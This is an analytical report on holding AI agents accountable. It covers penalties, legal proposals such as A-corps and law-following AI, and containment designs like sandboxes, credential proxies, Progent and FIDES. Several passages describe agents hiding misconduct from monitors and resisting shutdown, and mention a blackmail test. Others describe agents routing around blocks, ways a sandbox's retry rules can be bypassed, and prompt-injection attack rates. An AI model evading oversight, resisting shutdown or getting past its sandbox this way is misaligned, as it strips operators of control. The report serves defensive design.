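Ending the relationship seems to pose a different difficulty from the other two. An operator can usually stop a coding agent in seconds, without notice or severance pay, which is far easier than firing an engineer. Termination is still a good way to prevent further harm by that agent, but it probably loses its value as a threat.

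Kolt argues that building agents to care about money or freedom, so that penalties would deter them, could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have interests that competed with its operator's. It might, for example, choose a supplier that paid it a commission instead of one that offered the operator a better price. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says developers would then have created "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, which could weaken the operator's most dependable remedy.

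Monitoring alone does not replace deterrence. Kolt points out that it identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. The company's audit of one deletion in ten kept the engineer from skipping backup checks because the engineer feared being caught. If an agent has no such fear, the same audit would find a tenth of the checks it skipped, and only after the tables had been deleted. Kolt considers it promising but potentially perilous to use other AI agents as monitors, because they are open to the same risks as the agents they watch.

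### Whether incentives need feelings

Becker's theory needs only an actor whose choices respond to expected costs, so it could apply to a system that pursues a goal without feeling fear or shame. Corporations have no feelings, yet they respond to fines. Kolt acknowledges this comparison, which the legal scholar Lawrence Solum made in 1992, and also cites research suggesting that some AI systems tend to seek power. If an agent seeks resources because they help it reach its goal, the threat of losing them could in principle affect its behaviour. Leibo and colleagues mention a related argument that AI systems that owned property would have something to lose, which is one reason some legal scholars favour giving them certain rights.

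This reply shows that penalties can in principle deter an AI agent, but it leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. A corporation responds to fines because its managers and shareholders are people who want to keep their money. Someone would have to build an equivalent motive into an agent. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt cites, argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if the robot's programming takes the penalty into account. But a developer who could reliably make an agent weigh the penalty for deleting customer records could presumably also train it not to delete them. A penalty would be more useful where the developer can recognise a bad outcome but cannot list in advance all the actions that might lead to it.

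Penalties could also encourage an agent to hide its misconduct, because an actor can lower its expected penalty either by behaving well or by becoming harder to catch. An engineer who would be fined for skipping a backup check, for example, could do the check or tamper with the audit log. If an agent's good behaviour depended on the chance of being caught, it would have a reason to avoid or mislead its monitor, and a safeguard meant to support the monitor would weaken it. An agent might also accept the penalty whenever the gain was large enough.

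How much this matters depends on how current models respond to threats of a penalty, which is an empirical question. Until that is known, it seems unwise for an operator to count deterrence as one of an agent's layers of defence.

### What carries over from personnel security

Organisations have a discipline for dealing with trusted people who turn out to be harmful. Martin, a former head of the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, ask how much of it would work on AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well if "entity" replaces "person".

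*I'm Sorry Dave* sets out measures for the two kinds of insider side by side. The main ones are:

| Purpose | Human insiders | AI insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before granting access | Identity, work history, criminal record, security interview | Tests before deployment, documentation of the model, review of its training data |
| Limits on access and data | Access controls, data loss prevention | The same |
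| Guidance | Training, behavioural controls | Prompts and instructions, training for the users |
| Detection | Automated monitoring, reporting channels, investigation | The same |
| Sanctions | Disciplinary measures | Decommissioning |
| Departure | Exit procedures | None listed |

Measures that limit or observe behaviour carry over most directly to AI agents. A rule that blocks emailing the customer database to an outside address works the same way whether the sender is an employee or an AI agent. Checks before granting access need more adaptation. An AI system has no passport or criminal record, and Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks on job applicants apply to it directly. They suggest treating a model's documentation as a kind of CV. However, organisations can test a model far more thoroughly than a job applicant, because a model does not get tired. They need to repeat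 the tests when the model changes, and Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may not get the same scrutiny as the original system.

Sanctions carry over least well to AI agents. Decommissioning removes a harmful system, but Martin and Mercer do not explain how the prospect of it would influence one. Their table lists incentives and deterrence for both human and AI insiders. In the text, deterring human insiders means making would-be wrongdoers feel that they are likely to be caught, while deterrence for AI insiders means persuading outside attackers that any attempt to plant, recruit or manipulate an AI system would fail and be exposed. This is sensible because the attackers are people, but it does nothing about an agent that misbehaves without their help.

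The two versions of the article also differ on what an AI system might do when it is about to be removed. In March 2025, Martin and Mercer thought it unlikely that one would turn hostile solely because it was going to be decommissioned, reasoning that language models are not self-aware. The version published in October omits that passage and includes the blackmail test. A cautious operator would withdraw an agent's access before telling it anything about its replacement, as some companies do with departing staff.

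Martin and Mercer admit that personnel security rests on limited evidence. A measure that carries over to agents may therefore not work well, even on people.

### Removing opportunities

Criminology also offers an approach that relies much less on fear of punishment. Ronald Clarke, who began this work at the British Home Office in the 1970s, called it situational crime prevention. He proposed changing the settings in which crimes occur rather than the people who commit them, for example by making crimes harder to commit or less rewarding. In an early example, West Germany required steering locks on every car in the 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain at first required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones.

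Some of Clarke's techniques suit AI agents better than others. Some, such as better surveillance, rely on deterrence because they work by making offenders think they are more likely to be caught. Others make a crime take more effort, which may put off a thief in a hurry, but an agent can try hundreds of routes without tiring. The techniques that should carry over best are those that remove the opportunity or the target. If the test environment contains only invented customer records, an agent working there cannot leak real ones, whatever its goals or its chance of being caught.

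Situational prevention sometimes only moves offenders elsewhere, as it did the British car thieves, and this is a common objection to it. But Nagin reports that studies of extra policing at high-crime locations found no material shift of crime to the surrounding streets, where crime sometimes fell as well. It would be risky to expect the same of agents. Many people give up when they find a door locked, but an agent with a task to finish may keep looking for another way in, as Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models do. An operator who closes one route should therefore look for other routes to the same harm, and preferably protect the target itself.

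Prevention of this kind can inconvenience everyone, which is partly why societies rely on penalties. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, quoted by Kolt, observe that the law punishes bank robbers rather than searching every customer who enters a bank. But software can check every action an AI agent proposes, and the agent, unlike a bank customer, will not resent it. The remaining drawbacks are delay, the use of computing power, and harmless actions blocked by mistake.

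### What could replace sanctions

Sanctions have purposes besides deterrence. Leibo and colleagues say that they also remove a faulty actor, allow it to reform and satisfy people's desire for justice, and Kolt adds that liability compensates victims. An operator who cannot rely on sanctions has to find other ways to serve these purposes.

Restraint before the act has the most direct substitutes: permissions, sandboxes and monitors that can stop an action in time. Sarig argues that because agents work so fast, finding a dangerous action in a log is too late. Martin and Mercer want operators to guard against "privilege creep", in which an employee or an agent gradually accumulates access it no longer needs. They accept that a determined insider can usually get around access controls, and suggest having models from different vendors check one another's output. An operator would still have to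 measure how often the models miss the same problems.

An operator can remove an offending agent by shutting it down and cancelling its credentials, but keeping it from coming back is harder. Leibo and colleagues propose that agents register before they can take part in the economy, with a title that authorities could revoke. Companies that provide base models would check an agent's credentials against a registry of sanctions before serving it. Records of which agent created which would make copies easier to trace, and new agents from a sanctioned operator might start on probation. These measures would make it harder for an agent to return under a new identity, as bodies and relationships do to a greater extent for people. But they would reach only agents that need the services of participating companies, and Leibo and colleagues expect that some sanctioned agents would move to the informal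 economy. The problem is more manageable within a single organisation, because the operator controls which agents run. The operator still needs another way to get the work done, or it may be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

Repair means compensating victims and correcting the agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents could have money set aside or insurance to cover the damage they cause. Kolt would make people and companies liable according to how well each could have prevented the harm and can afford to remedy it. Both ideas raise legal questions. Correcting an agent is the counterpart of reforming an offender. The operator narrows its permissions or rewrites its instructions, or the developer retrains the model. Detailed logs help with both compensation and correction because they show what went wrong and who could have stopped it. People harmed by an agent may still want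 to see someone punished, and none of these measures satisfies that desire.

Punishing one person also sends a signal to others. When an AI agent is punished, the most useful audience for that signal is probably the people who choose and run agents. Kolt supports logs, real-time tracking and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity. Martin and Mercer imagine a body such as the UK AI Security Institute keeping records of wrongdoing by AI systems, which organisations could consult before deploying one. A company whose agents appeared in those records would have reason to worry about its reputation, even if the agents didn't care about theirs.

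Agents can learn from one another's failures more directly than people do. Firing an engineer for skipping a backup check may not change how other engineers behave, but when an operator adds a rule that blocks deletions without a recent backup, it applies to every agent at once. The ease of copying that makes agents hard to punish helps here, though it also means that every copy shares any undiscovered flaw.

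## Legal proposals for making agents or their operators answerable

If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records today, the customers cannot sue the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold rights and owe duties, and the law handles an AI system's actions by tracing them back to people or companies. Some legal scholars think this can work well enough. Others want developers to design agents to respect the law, or want agents to own property that a court could seize. All of these proposals need records of which agent acted and on whose behalf, and most do little about irreversible harm.

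### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their operators ask for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their operators and treat the law only as a source of risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. If a company told its agent to destroy records that a court had ordered the company to keep, a law-following agent would refuse, whereas a henchman would weigh the chance of being found out.

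The proposal for law-following agents aims to prevent violations rather than deter them. People obey the law partly because they fear penalties and partly because they respect it, and the proposal tries to reproduce only the respect. It therefore avoids most of the obstacles to punishing agents, since a law-following agent does not have to value money or keep a stable identity.

O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier writers imagined. Future agents could look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would not have to obey every law perfectly and could take some legal risks. The core of criminal and constitutional law matters most, along with basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

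O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent that exercises government power should first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. The case for such a requirement is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits and so makes liability a weak safeguard. A government staffed by henchmen would also have fewer employees who might refuse an unlawful order. Elsewhere, fines and lawsuits could discourage people from building or using henchmen.

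The main difficulty is that the law currently places no duties on AI. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. One solution is a legal fiction under which an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This requires no new legal category, but O'Keefe expects it to become strained as agents do things that no human can, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or erasing their own memories. The fiction also fails for laws written specifically for AI, because a human could not break them.

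O'Keefe would rather make agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. This would also help victims claim compensation from operators. Employers generally have to pay for torts that their employees commit at work, but only if the employee has committed one. To extend that rule to agents, a court would need to find that the agent had breached a duty.

A legal duty would not ensure that an agent complies, however. Compliance would depend mainly on training, so this safeguard would sometimes fail, and someone would have to measure how often. An agent can misjudge what it is doing or what the law requires, and a monitor built on the same model may make the same mistake. A lot of damage is also legal, and an agent that destroys its own company's product designs, for example, has probably committed no crime.

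An operator who relied on this proposal would have to test, in realistic conditions, whether the agent refuses illegal requests. The logs would need to include instructions and refusals as well as actions, so that an investigator could tell whether the operator requested an illegal act or the agent initiated it. Permissions and sandboxes would still have to guard against harmful acts that the agent classifies as lawful.

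### The A-corp

To punish an agent, a court first has to find it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the user cannot establish which agent was responsible.

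Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The managing agent would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to issue limited permissions to other agents. These might let one agent inspect the network settings and another spend up to $100. Each legally recognised action would carry a digital signature that a bank or website could check against a public registry. Investigators could follow the chain of permissions from the action to the A-corp and its human owner. Web browsers already use similar technology to verify the identity of websites.

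Arbel and colleagues think identifying an agent's owner is not enough. Owners may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful owner cannot foresee or check every decision an agent makes. They ask readers to imagine a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murderous rampage but could never act against the employee.

The A-corp's own assets are supposed to fill this gap. Agents need computing power to do anything, and an A-corp that pays damages has less money to buy it. An agent pursuing almost any goal would therefore have a reason to avoid lawsuits.

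To deter harm, a penalty has to frustrate the goals of the agents responsible. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. They expect A-corps to solve this problem without outside help. An agent that controls an A-corp's money would share control only with agents whose goals match its own, and A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. This prediction is untested because the market does not yet exist, and an A-corp could do a lot of damage before going bankrupt.

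Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, doubts that the penalty would reach the right target. An agent could do its risky work outside its A-corp, spread its assets over several A-corps, or leak its key so that a signature no longer identified anyone in particular. Arbel and colleagues respond to the point about several A-corps. They argue that each one would cost money to register and fund, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Pearson answers that an independent agent may have hardly any internal operations that splitting itself this way would disrupt.

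Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. They want the law to eventually require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, and to make businesses check an agent's credentials much as banks check their customers' identities. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

Giving an agent the key to an A-corp also conflicts sharply with least privilege, one of the other safeguards, because the key lets the agent spend money, sign contracts and delegate authority. The operator would be increasing the agent's power to do harm in order to have something to take away from it.

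### Capital, insurance and punishment

Requiring agents to be backed by money or insurance would be a smaller step than creating a new kind of company. Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners could grant to the people they enslaved for use in business. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that covers the damage an agent might cause.

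For agents with no identifiable owner, Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. The comparison is useful, but a ship is valuable and hard to copy, whereas seizing one copy of a program may achieve very little. A court would probably do better to seize the agent's funds or revoke its right to operate.

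Pearson explores capital requirements for "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or company. The idea is inspired by the rules that make banks hold capital against losses, and Pearson presents it as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation. An agent would have to have a stable identity, value money, and keep its assets where a court could reach them. Pearson would prefer to enforce the requirements through providers of computing power, who would rent it only to registered agents. Agents on private hardware would escape this control.

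Few agents would have enough money to cover the worst harm they could cause, so Pearson considers compulsory insurance, as is required of drivers. Premiums encourage care only if they reflect past losses, and an agent that can change its identity can leave its record behind. Insurance can also make the insured less careful.

Pearson expects financial penalties to work best on agents that usually behave well but sometimes cut corners, and doubts that they would stop a malicious one. Penalties could even make matters worse, because an agent can treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and the agents keenest on money might end up with most of it. An agent might also rewrite its instructions to ignore fines. Compensating victims is a better reason to require capital than deterrence, since the money can reach them even if the agent was not deterred.

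Criminal punishment would go further. In 2015 Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. For an exhibition, artists had given it $100 a week in bitcoin to spend on an online marketplace, and it had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned everything except the ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* to introduce a harder one, in which an AI system does something criminal but no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

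Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified, although they do not find the idea conceptually absurd. They argue that the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own, and that punishing an AI system could express condemnation and deter future offences. But they object that it would require radical legal changes, might harm innocent people connected with the system, and could lead to demands for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

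Pearson reports that a few US states have introduced bills that would bar AI from legal personhood, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting agents own and manage corporations.

Capital, insurance and punishment all require an agent to keep the same identity from the act to the penalty. Each agent would need its own credentials and accounts, and the operator would have to stop it from passing them on. An insurer would also want logs of near misses, because an agent that has not yet caused a loss may still be dangerous.

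### Penalties on people and companies

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose legal personhood for agents because companies could use it to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. When the customer claimed the discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

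Desai and Riedl want the companies behind agents to remain responsible for them. In this report's terms, they would keep deterrence for people and use prevention for agents, because they think it is a mistake to control software with incentives designed for people when its actions can be limited directly. For example, many agents use online services through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The service can require a verified account, restrict the number of requests and reject suspicious ones.

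These limits have gaps. Some agents can type any command a person could. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this gets around barriers that depend on an agent not knowing about other services, but they reply that the agent would still need to log in. An agent that has found a valid production password can log in, and if it is working inside its operator's own systems, no outside company will check its requests.

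An agent can also serve the wrong party without breaking any technical rule. Suppose a user wants a record player for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the first shop pays the agent's provider a commission. The law requires human agents to be loyal to the person they act for. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to meet the same standard and to disclose that they are acting for someone else. An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), explains that disclosure helps liability fall on the right person. A human agent who spends $150 when authorised to spend $100 may have to pay the extra $50, but nobody can collect that money from software.

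Deciding who should pay instead can be difficult. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion that courts look at who was involved, who supervised the agent and who could directly control it. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's view that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that the question is even harder when agents hire people. Someone paid to deliver a parcel may not know what an agent is using it for.

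Liability deters an actor only up to the value of the assets that a court can seize, so even a clear rule will not deter an operator who cannot pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Pearson credits Steven Shavell with formalising it.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to other people, and a sandbox costing $20,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The sandbox reduces the expected harm by $90,000 a year, so it is well worth its cost. But an operator with only $200,000 can lose no more than that, so the sandbox reduces its expected loss by just $1,800 a year. On purely financial grounds, the operator will not buy the sandbox unless it has more than about $2.2 million to lose.

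Poor records can also keep liability from deterring rich operators. If victims can prove who was responsible in only one case in five, the sandbox saves a company that could pay the full $10 million an average of $18,000 a year, which is less than the sandbox costs. Whether liability deters operators therefore depends partly on logs. An operator that expects to be sued may prefer not to keep them, so the law probably has to require them.

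Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of small operators. If an insurer had to cover the full $10 million and charged for the expected loss, the sandbox would reduce the premium by $90,000. The insurer would need to verify that the sandbox existed and worked, and nobody yet has much data for pricing such risks.

### The law in December 2026

The UK can already penalise businesses whose AI agents mistreat consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, can fine a business up to 10% of its annual global turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). On 9 March 2026, the authority published guidance for businesses that use AI agents.

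Lewis Silkin also discusses a paper that a forum of four UK regulators published on 31 March. Its themes include auditable records and human involvement beyond rubber-stamping in decisions with legal or other significant consequences. The paper does not set policy, and its proposed next steps are mostly further research and discussion.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defect even if it was not negligent. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data used professionally. A company whose agent deleted its customer table would therefore have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other law. The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records. If a manufacturer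 fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court will presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

### What logs can prove, and what money cannot repair

A log that records only an account name may be almost useless in court. If an engineer, an agent and a backup script share a production password, the database will record the same user no matter which of them deletes the customer table. The operator needs to give each agent separate credentials and record who assigned the task, which model and instructions the agent used, what it did and who approved it. The agent must not be able to edit those records.

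Digital signatures make records harder to forge, but they prove only that someone used a particular key. If a prompt injection causes an agent to send customer data to an attacker, the signature on that action will still be valid. Under the A-corp proposal, the company would be liable anyway, because it could not argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. That rule helps victims get compensated, but investigators would still need the agent's inputs to discover that an attacker caused the act.

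A more basic limit of compensation is that it cannot undo some harms. Pearson gives the example of an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records and cannot pay to make them private again. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harm among the important objections to A-corps, but do not answer it. Taking an A-corp's assets afterwards would help little if the damage far exceeded them.

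Threatening to shut the agent down may not work either. Pearson warns that an agent facing certain shutdown has nothing left to lose. Repeated shutdowns might also favour agents that are good at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

For irreversible harm, the useful legal tools apply before the agent acts. One example is O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to require proof, before deployment, that an agent follows the law. The operator can also make some harms reversible. If there is a tested backup, deleting a customer table loses only a few hours of work, which damages can cover. A backup cannot make leaked records private again, so the operator has to prevent the agent from accessing private records.

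## How published systems combine permissions, sandboxing, monitoring and review

Several companies have published accounts of how their software keeps agents away from private records. The companies choose which failures to describe and seldom report how many harmful actions got through, so the accounts are weak evidence of how well the software works. They are still useful because they add to scarce documentation. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison complained that the makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and he praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

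### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's engineers divide an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and monitoring reduce the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have ruled out a year earlier. The engineers therefore limit the possible damage first, by restricting the environment the agent runs in, and then add training and monitoring. They have built three arrangements, and the choice between them depends largely on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

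The simplest system is a temporary container, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code in its chat product, claude.ai. A container is a closed-off part of a computer that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Anthropic adds gVisor, a program that screens the container's requests to that kernel. Everything runs on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. Users do not have to judge any commands, because none of them run on their machines. The code can damage only what is in the container unless it breaks out, which would put Anthropic's own systems and other customers' data at risk. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files.

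Claude Code runs on the user's machine because it needs the files there. Anthropic first let it read freely and asked the user to approve every write, command and network connection. Its users are mostly developers who can read commands, but they soon paid less attention and approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, commands can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and cannot use the network by default. The user now mainly reviews exceptions, and must be able to judge from a command whether it should get wider access. The agent can still damage anything in the project folder.

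Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and add-on programs that give it more tools run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless someone has changed a setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a model judge decides whether to allow this, the software refuses, or the command runs without a check. A rule that approves a type of command in advance also approves the second attempt outside the sandbox, so one permissive rule can bypass both the permission check and the sandbox. An operator can switch off these second attempts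 and impose the stricter settings on every developer.

Anthropic separates permission modes, which decide whether an action runs, from isolation, which limits what a running action can reach. A model judge belongs with the permission modes, so a harmful command it approves can still reach anything the environment allows. For unsupervised work, Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader sandbox.

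The third arrangement is for Claude Cowork, which does general office work for people who may not be able to read a command. Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge exceptions, so it built a fixed boundary using a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. The user still has to judge which folders to share and whether the agent may write or delete there. Nothing else on the user's computer is visible inside the virtual machine. Passwords stay outside, and the virtual machine receives only a token for the current session. The agent can damage anything in the shared folders, as well as anything it can reach through services the user connects.

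At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside. Only the code that the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. The engineers consider the effect on security minimal, but permission software on the user's computer, rather than the virtual machine, now controls the agent's own file reads and writes.

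Isolation also made monitoring harder. Many companies run software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack, but it cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic's engineers admit that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator who adds a sandbox may therefore need another way to monitor what happens inside it.

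Anthropic's account dates from May 2026, and InfoQ's July summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, matches it, but Cowork has since changed. On 7 July, Anthropic announced that Cowork would run sessions remotely. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* now lists this as the default, with the local virtual machine kept for existing desktop installations. Each remote session runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. All its traffic must pass through a proxy that relays and checks network requests, and the sandbox cannot reconfigure this proxy. The agent reaches the user's files only through the desktop app, which checks each request against the folders the user has connected. Cowork now resembles the temporary container, except that it can still change files on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product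 page, deletions need the user's approval.

| Arrangement | What enforces the limit | What the user must judge | What the agent can still damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | gVisor and Anthropic's servers | No commands | Files in the session |
| Sandbox with approvals (Claude Code) | The user's operating system, if the sandbox is on | Whether a command should run outside the limits | The project folder, and more if someone approves it |
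| Local virtual machine (Cowork) | The virtual machine for code, permission software for file tools | Which folders and services to connect | Those folders and services |
| Remote session (Cowork since July 2026) | A sandbox and proxy on Anthropic's servers, plus the desktop app | Which folders and services to connect | Those folders and services |

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates faults in cloud services and can restart or change those services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, two of its engineers, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), explain how they redesigned it after a year in production. They had concluded that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. In the first version, the software that governed the agent sat on the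 same machine as the code the agent wrote, so the agent could read that software and work around it. The engineers moved control out of the agent's reach and into the runtime, the software that carries out its actions.

Suppose the agent has found a bug and wants to upload a fix to a code repository. The commands it writes run in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separate from where its reasoning happens. The upload program asks for a login and receives a placeholder that is useless by itself. When the request leaves the virtual machine, a proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that nobody has used it before. If these checks pass, the proxy replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. The agent can use this credential without ever holding it, so it cannot leak it or save it for later.

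This does not protect secrets that appear in ordinary data, such as a password in a log file. Microsoft's engineers are testing a filter that removes these secrets before the model reads the data.

A valid login does not prevent a mistaken action, so the next layer is approval. The agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete. The engineers find this safe but crude, because it treats restarting a spare test machine like restarting one that customers depend on. They are building a guard, separate from the agent's reasoning, that evaluates the operation, its target and the evidence for it. If a safety check returned no result, for example, the guard would stop the action for review. They describe this as the least settled part of the design.

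The remaining layer controls what each user can do through the agent. A shared agent may have more authority than a junior employee, who could then use it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. To prevent this, the runtime sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the user's role before the agent starts to reason. The agent must never extend the user's authority, although the environment can restrict it further.

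A customer may not get all of this by default. Microsoft's product documentation lists unrestricted network access as the default, but recommends it only for short-lived development or test environments without sensitive data. Microsoft also offers an autonomous mode in which the agent uses its own identity to make changes without waiting for approval. The engineers' article therefore describes what an operator can build with the product, and each operator has to check what is switched on.

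Microsoft says the product's layers operate independently, so that a compromise of one does not spread. It supports this claim with a description of the architecture rather than test results. The architecture has at least one shared component, a proxy that both filters outgoing traffic and attaches credentials, so one fault in the proxy could weaken both protections.

The engineers justify these limits by pointing out that no company gives a human operator unlimited access in return for a promise to be careful. An agent needs such limits more than a human operator does, because the operator also risks being fired for carelessness.

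### Rules set before the agent acts

Researchers have tried to go further by using fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take. They designed most of these systems to defend against prompt injection, and tested several on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert it.

CaMeL works out the steps of a task, and how data flows between them, from the user's trusted request alone, so untrusted data cannot change the program's course (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, *Progent*). If a user asks the agent to find a report and send it to a colleague, a sentence hidden in the report cannot add another step. Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Developers also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL.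 A plan made in advance fits poorly when the steps depend on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to do everything on a colleague's to-do list. CaMeL also offers no protection if the user's own request is harmful.

Progent, which Shi and colleagues developed, handles the to-do list by letting the rules change as the agent learns more. Each rule covers one tool and the values the agent may give it. One rule might let the agent send messages, but only to Alice. The software blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and proposes updates as results come in. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

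A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy would allow anything the old one did not, someone must approve the update. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks whether approval is needed. An injected instruction may cause the model to propose a new permission, but the permission cannot take effect until someone approves it.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. This result is little evidence about the solver, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system accept every proposed expansion, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The improvement came from rules that GPT-4o wrote and software enforced exactly. GPT-4o also ran the agent, so a misreading could have affected both the rules and the agent's actions. When a person reviewed the initial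 rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which suggests that this review would not take much effort, at least on tasks like these.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with models that resist injection better. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent left about 7% of the successful attacks on that model, compared with 2.5% of those on GPT-4o. Eckhardt and Lee's model of uneven difficulty would predict this, since attacks that beat a resistant model are probably harder for the next layer to stop too. With rates this low, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

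Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. For instance, if the agent has to buy a product, a seller's planted text may persuade it to choose the wrong one. Progent also does not cover what the agent writes to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that malicious text in a tool's output could cause an update that relaxes the rules. Progent's solver would detect the relaxation, but this helps only if the person or program responsible for approving it refuses.

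*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that controls how information moves through an agent. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for how confidential it is and one for how far the agent can trust it. When the agent combines pieces of data, the result inherits the restrictions on all of them. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carol another, a summary of both may go only to Ben. Software checks the labels against a fixed policy before any consequential action. For example, the policy might stop an agent that has read an email from a stranger from sending anything to an outside address.

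An agent under such a policy would soon be unable to do much, because most tasks involve some untrusted data. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass between tools without reading. If the model needs information from the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

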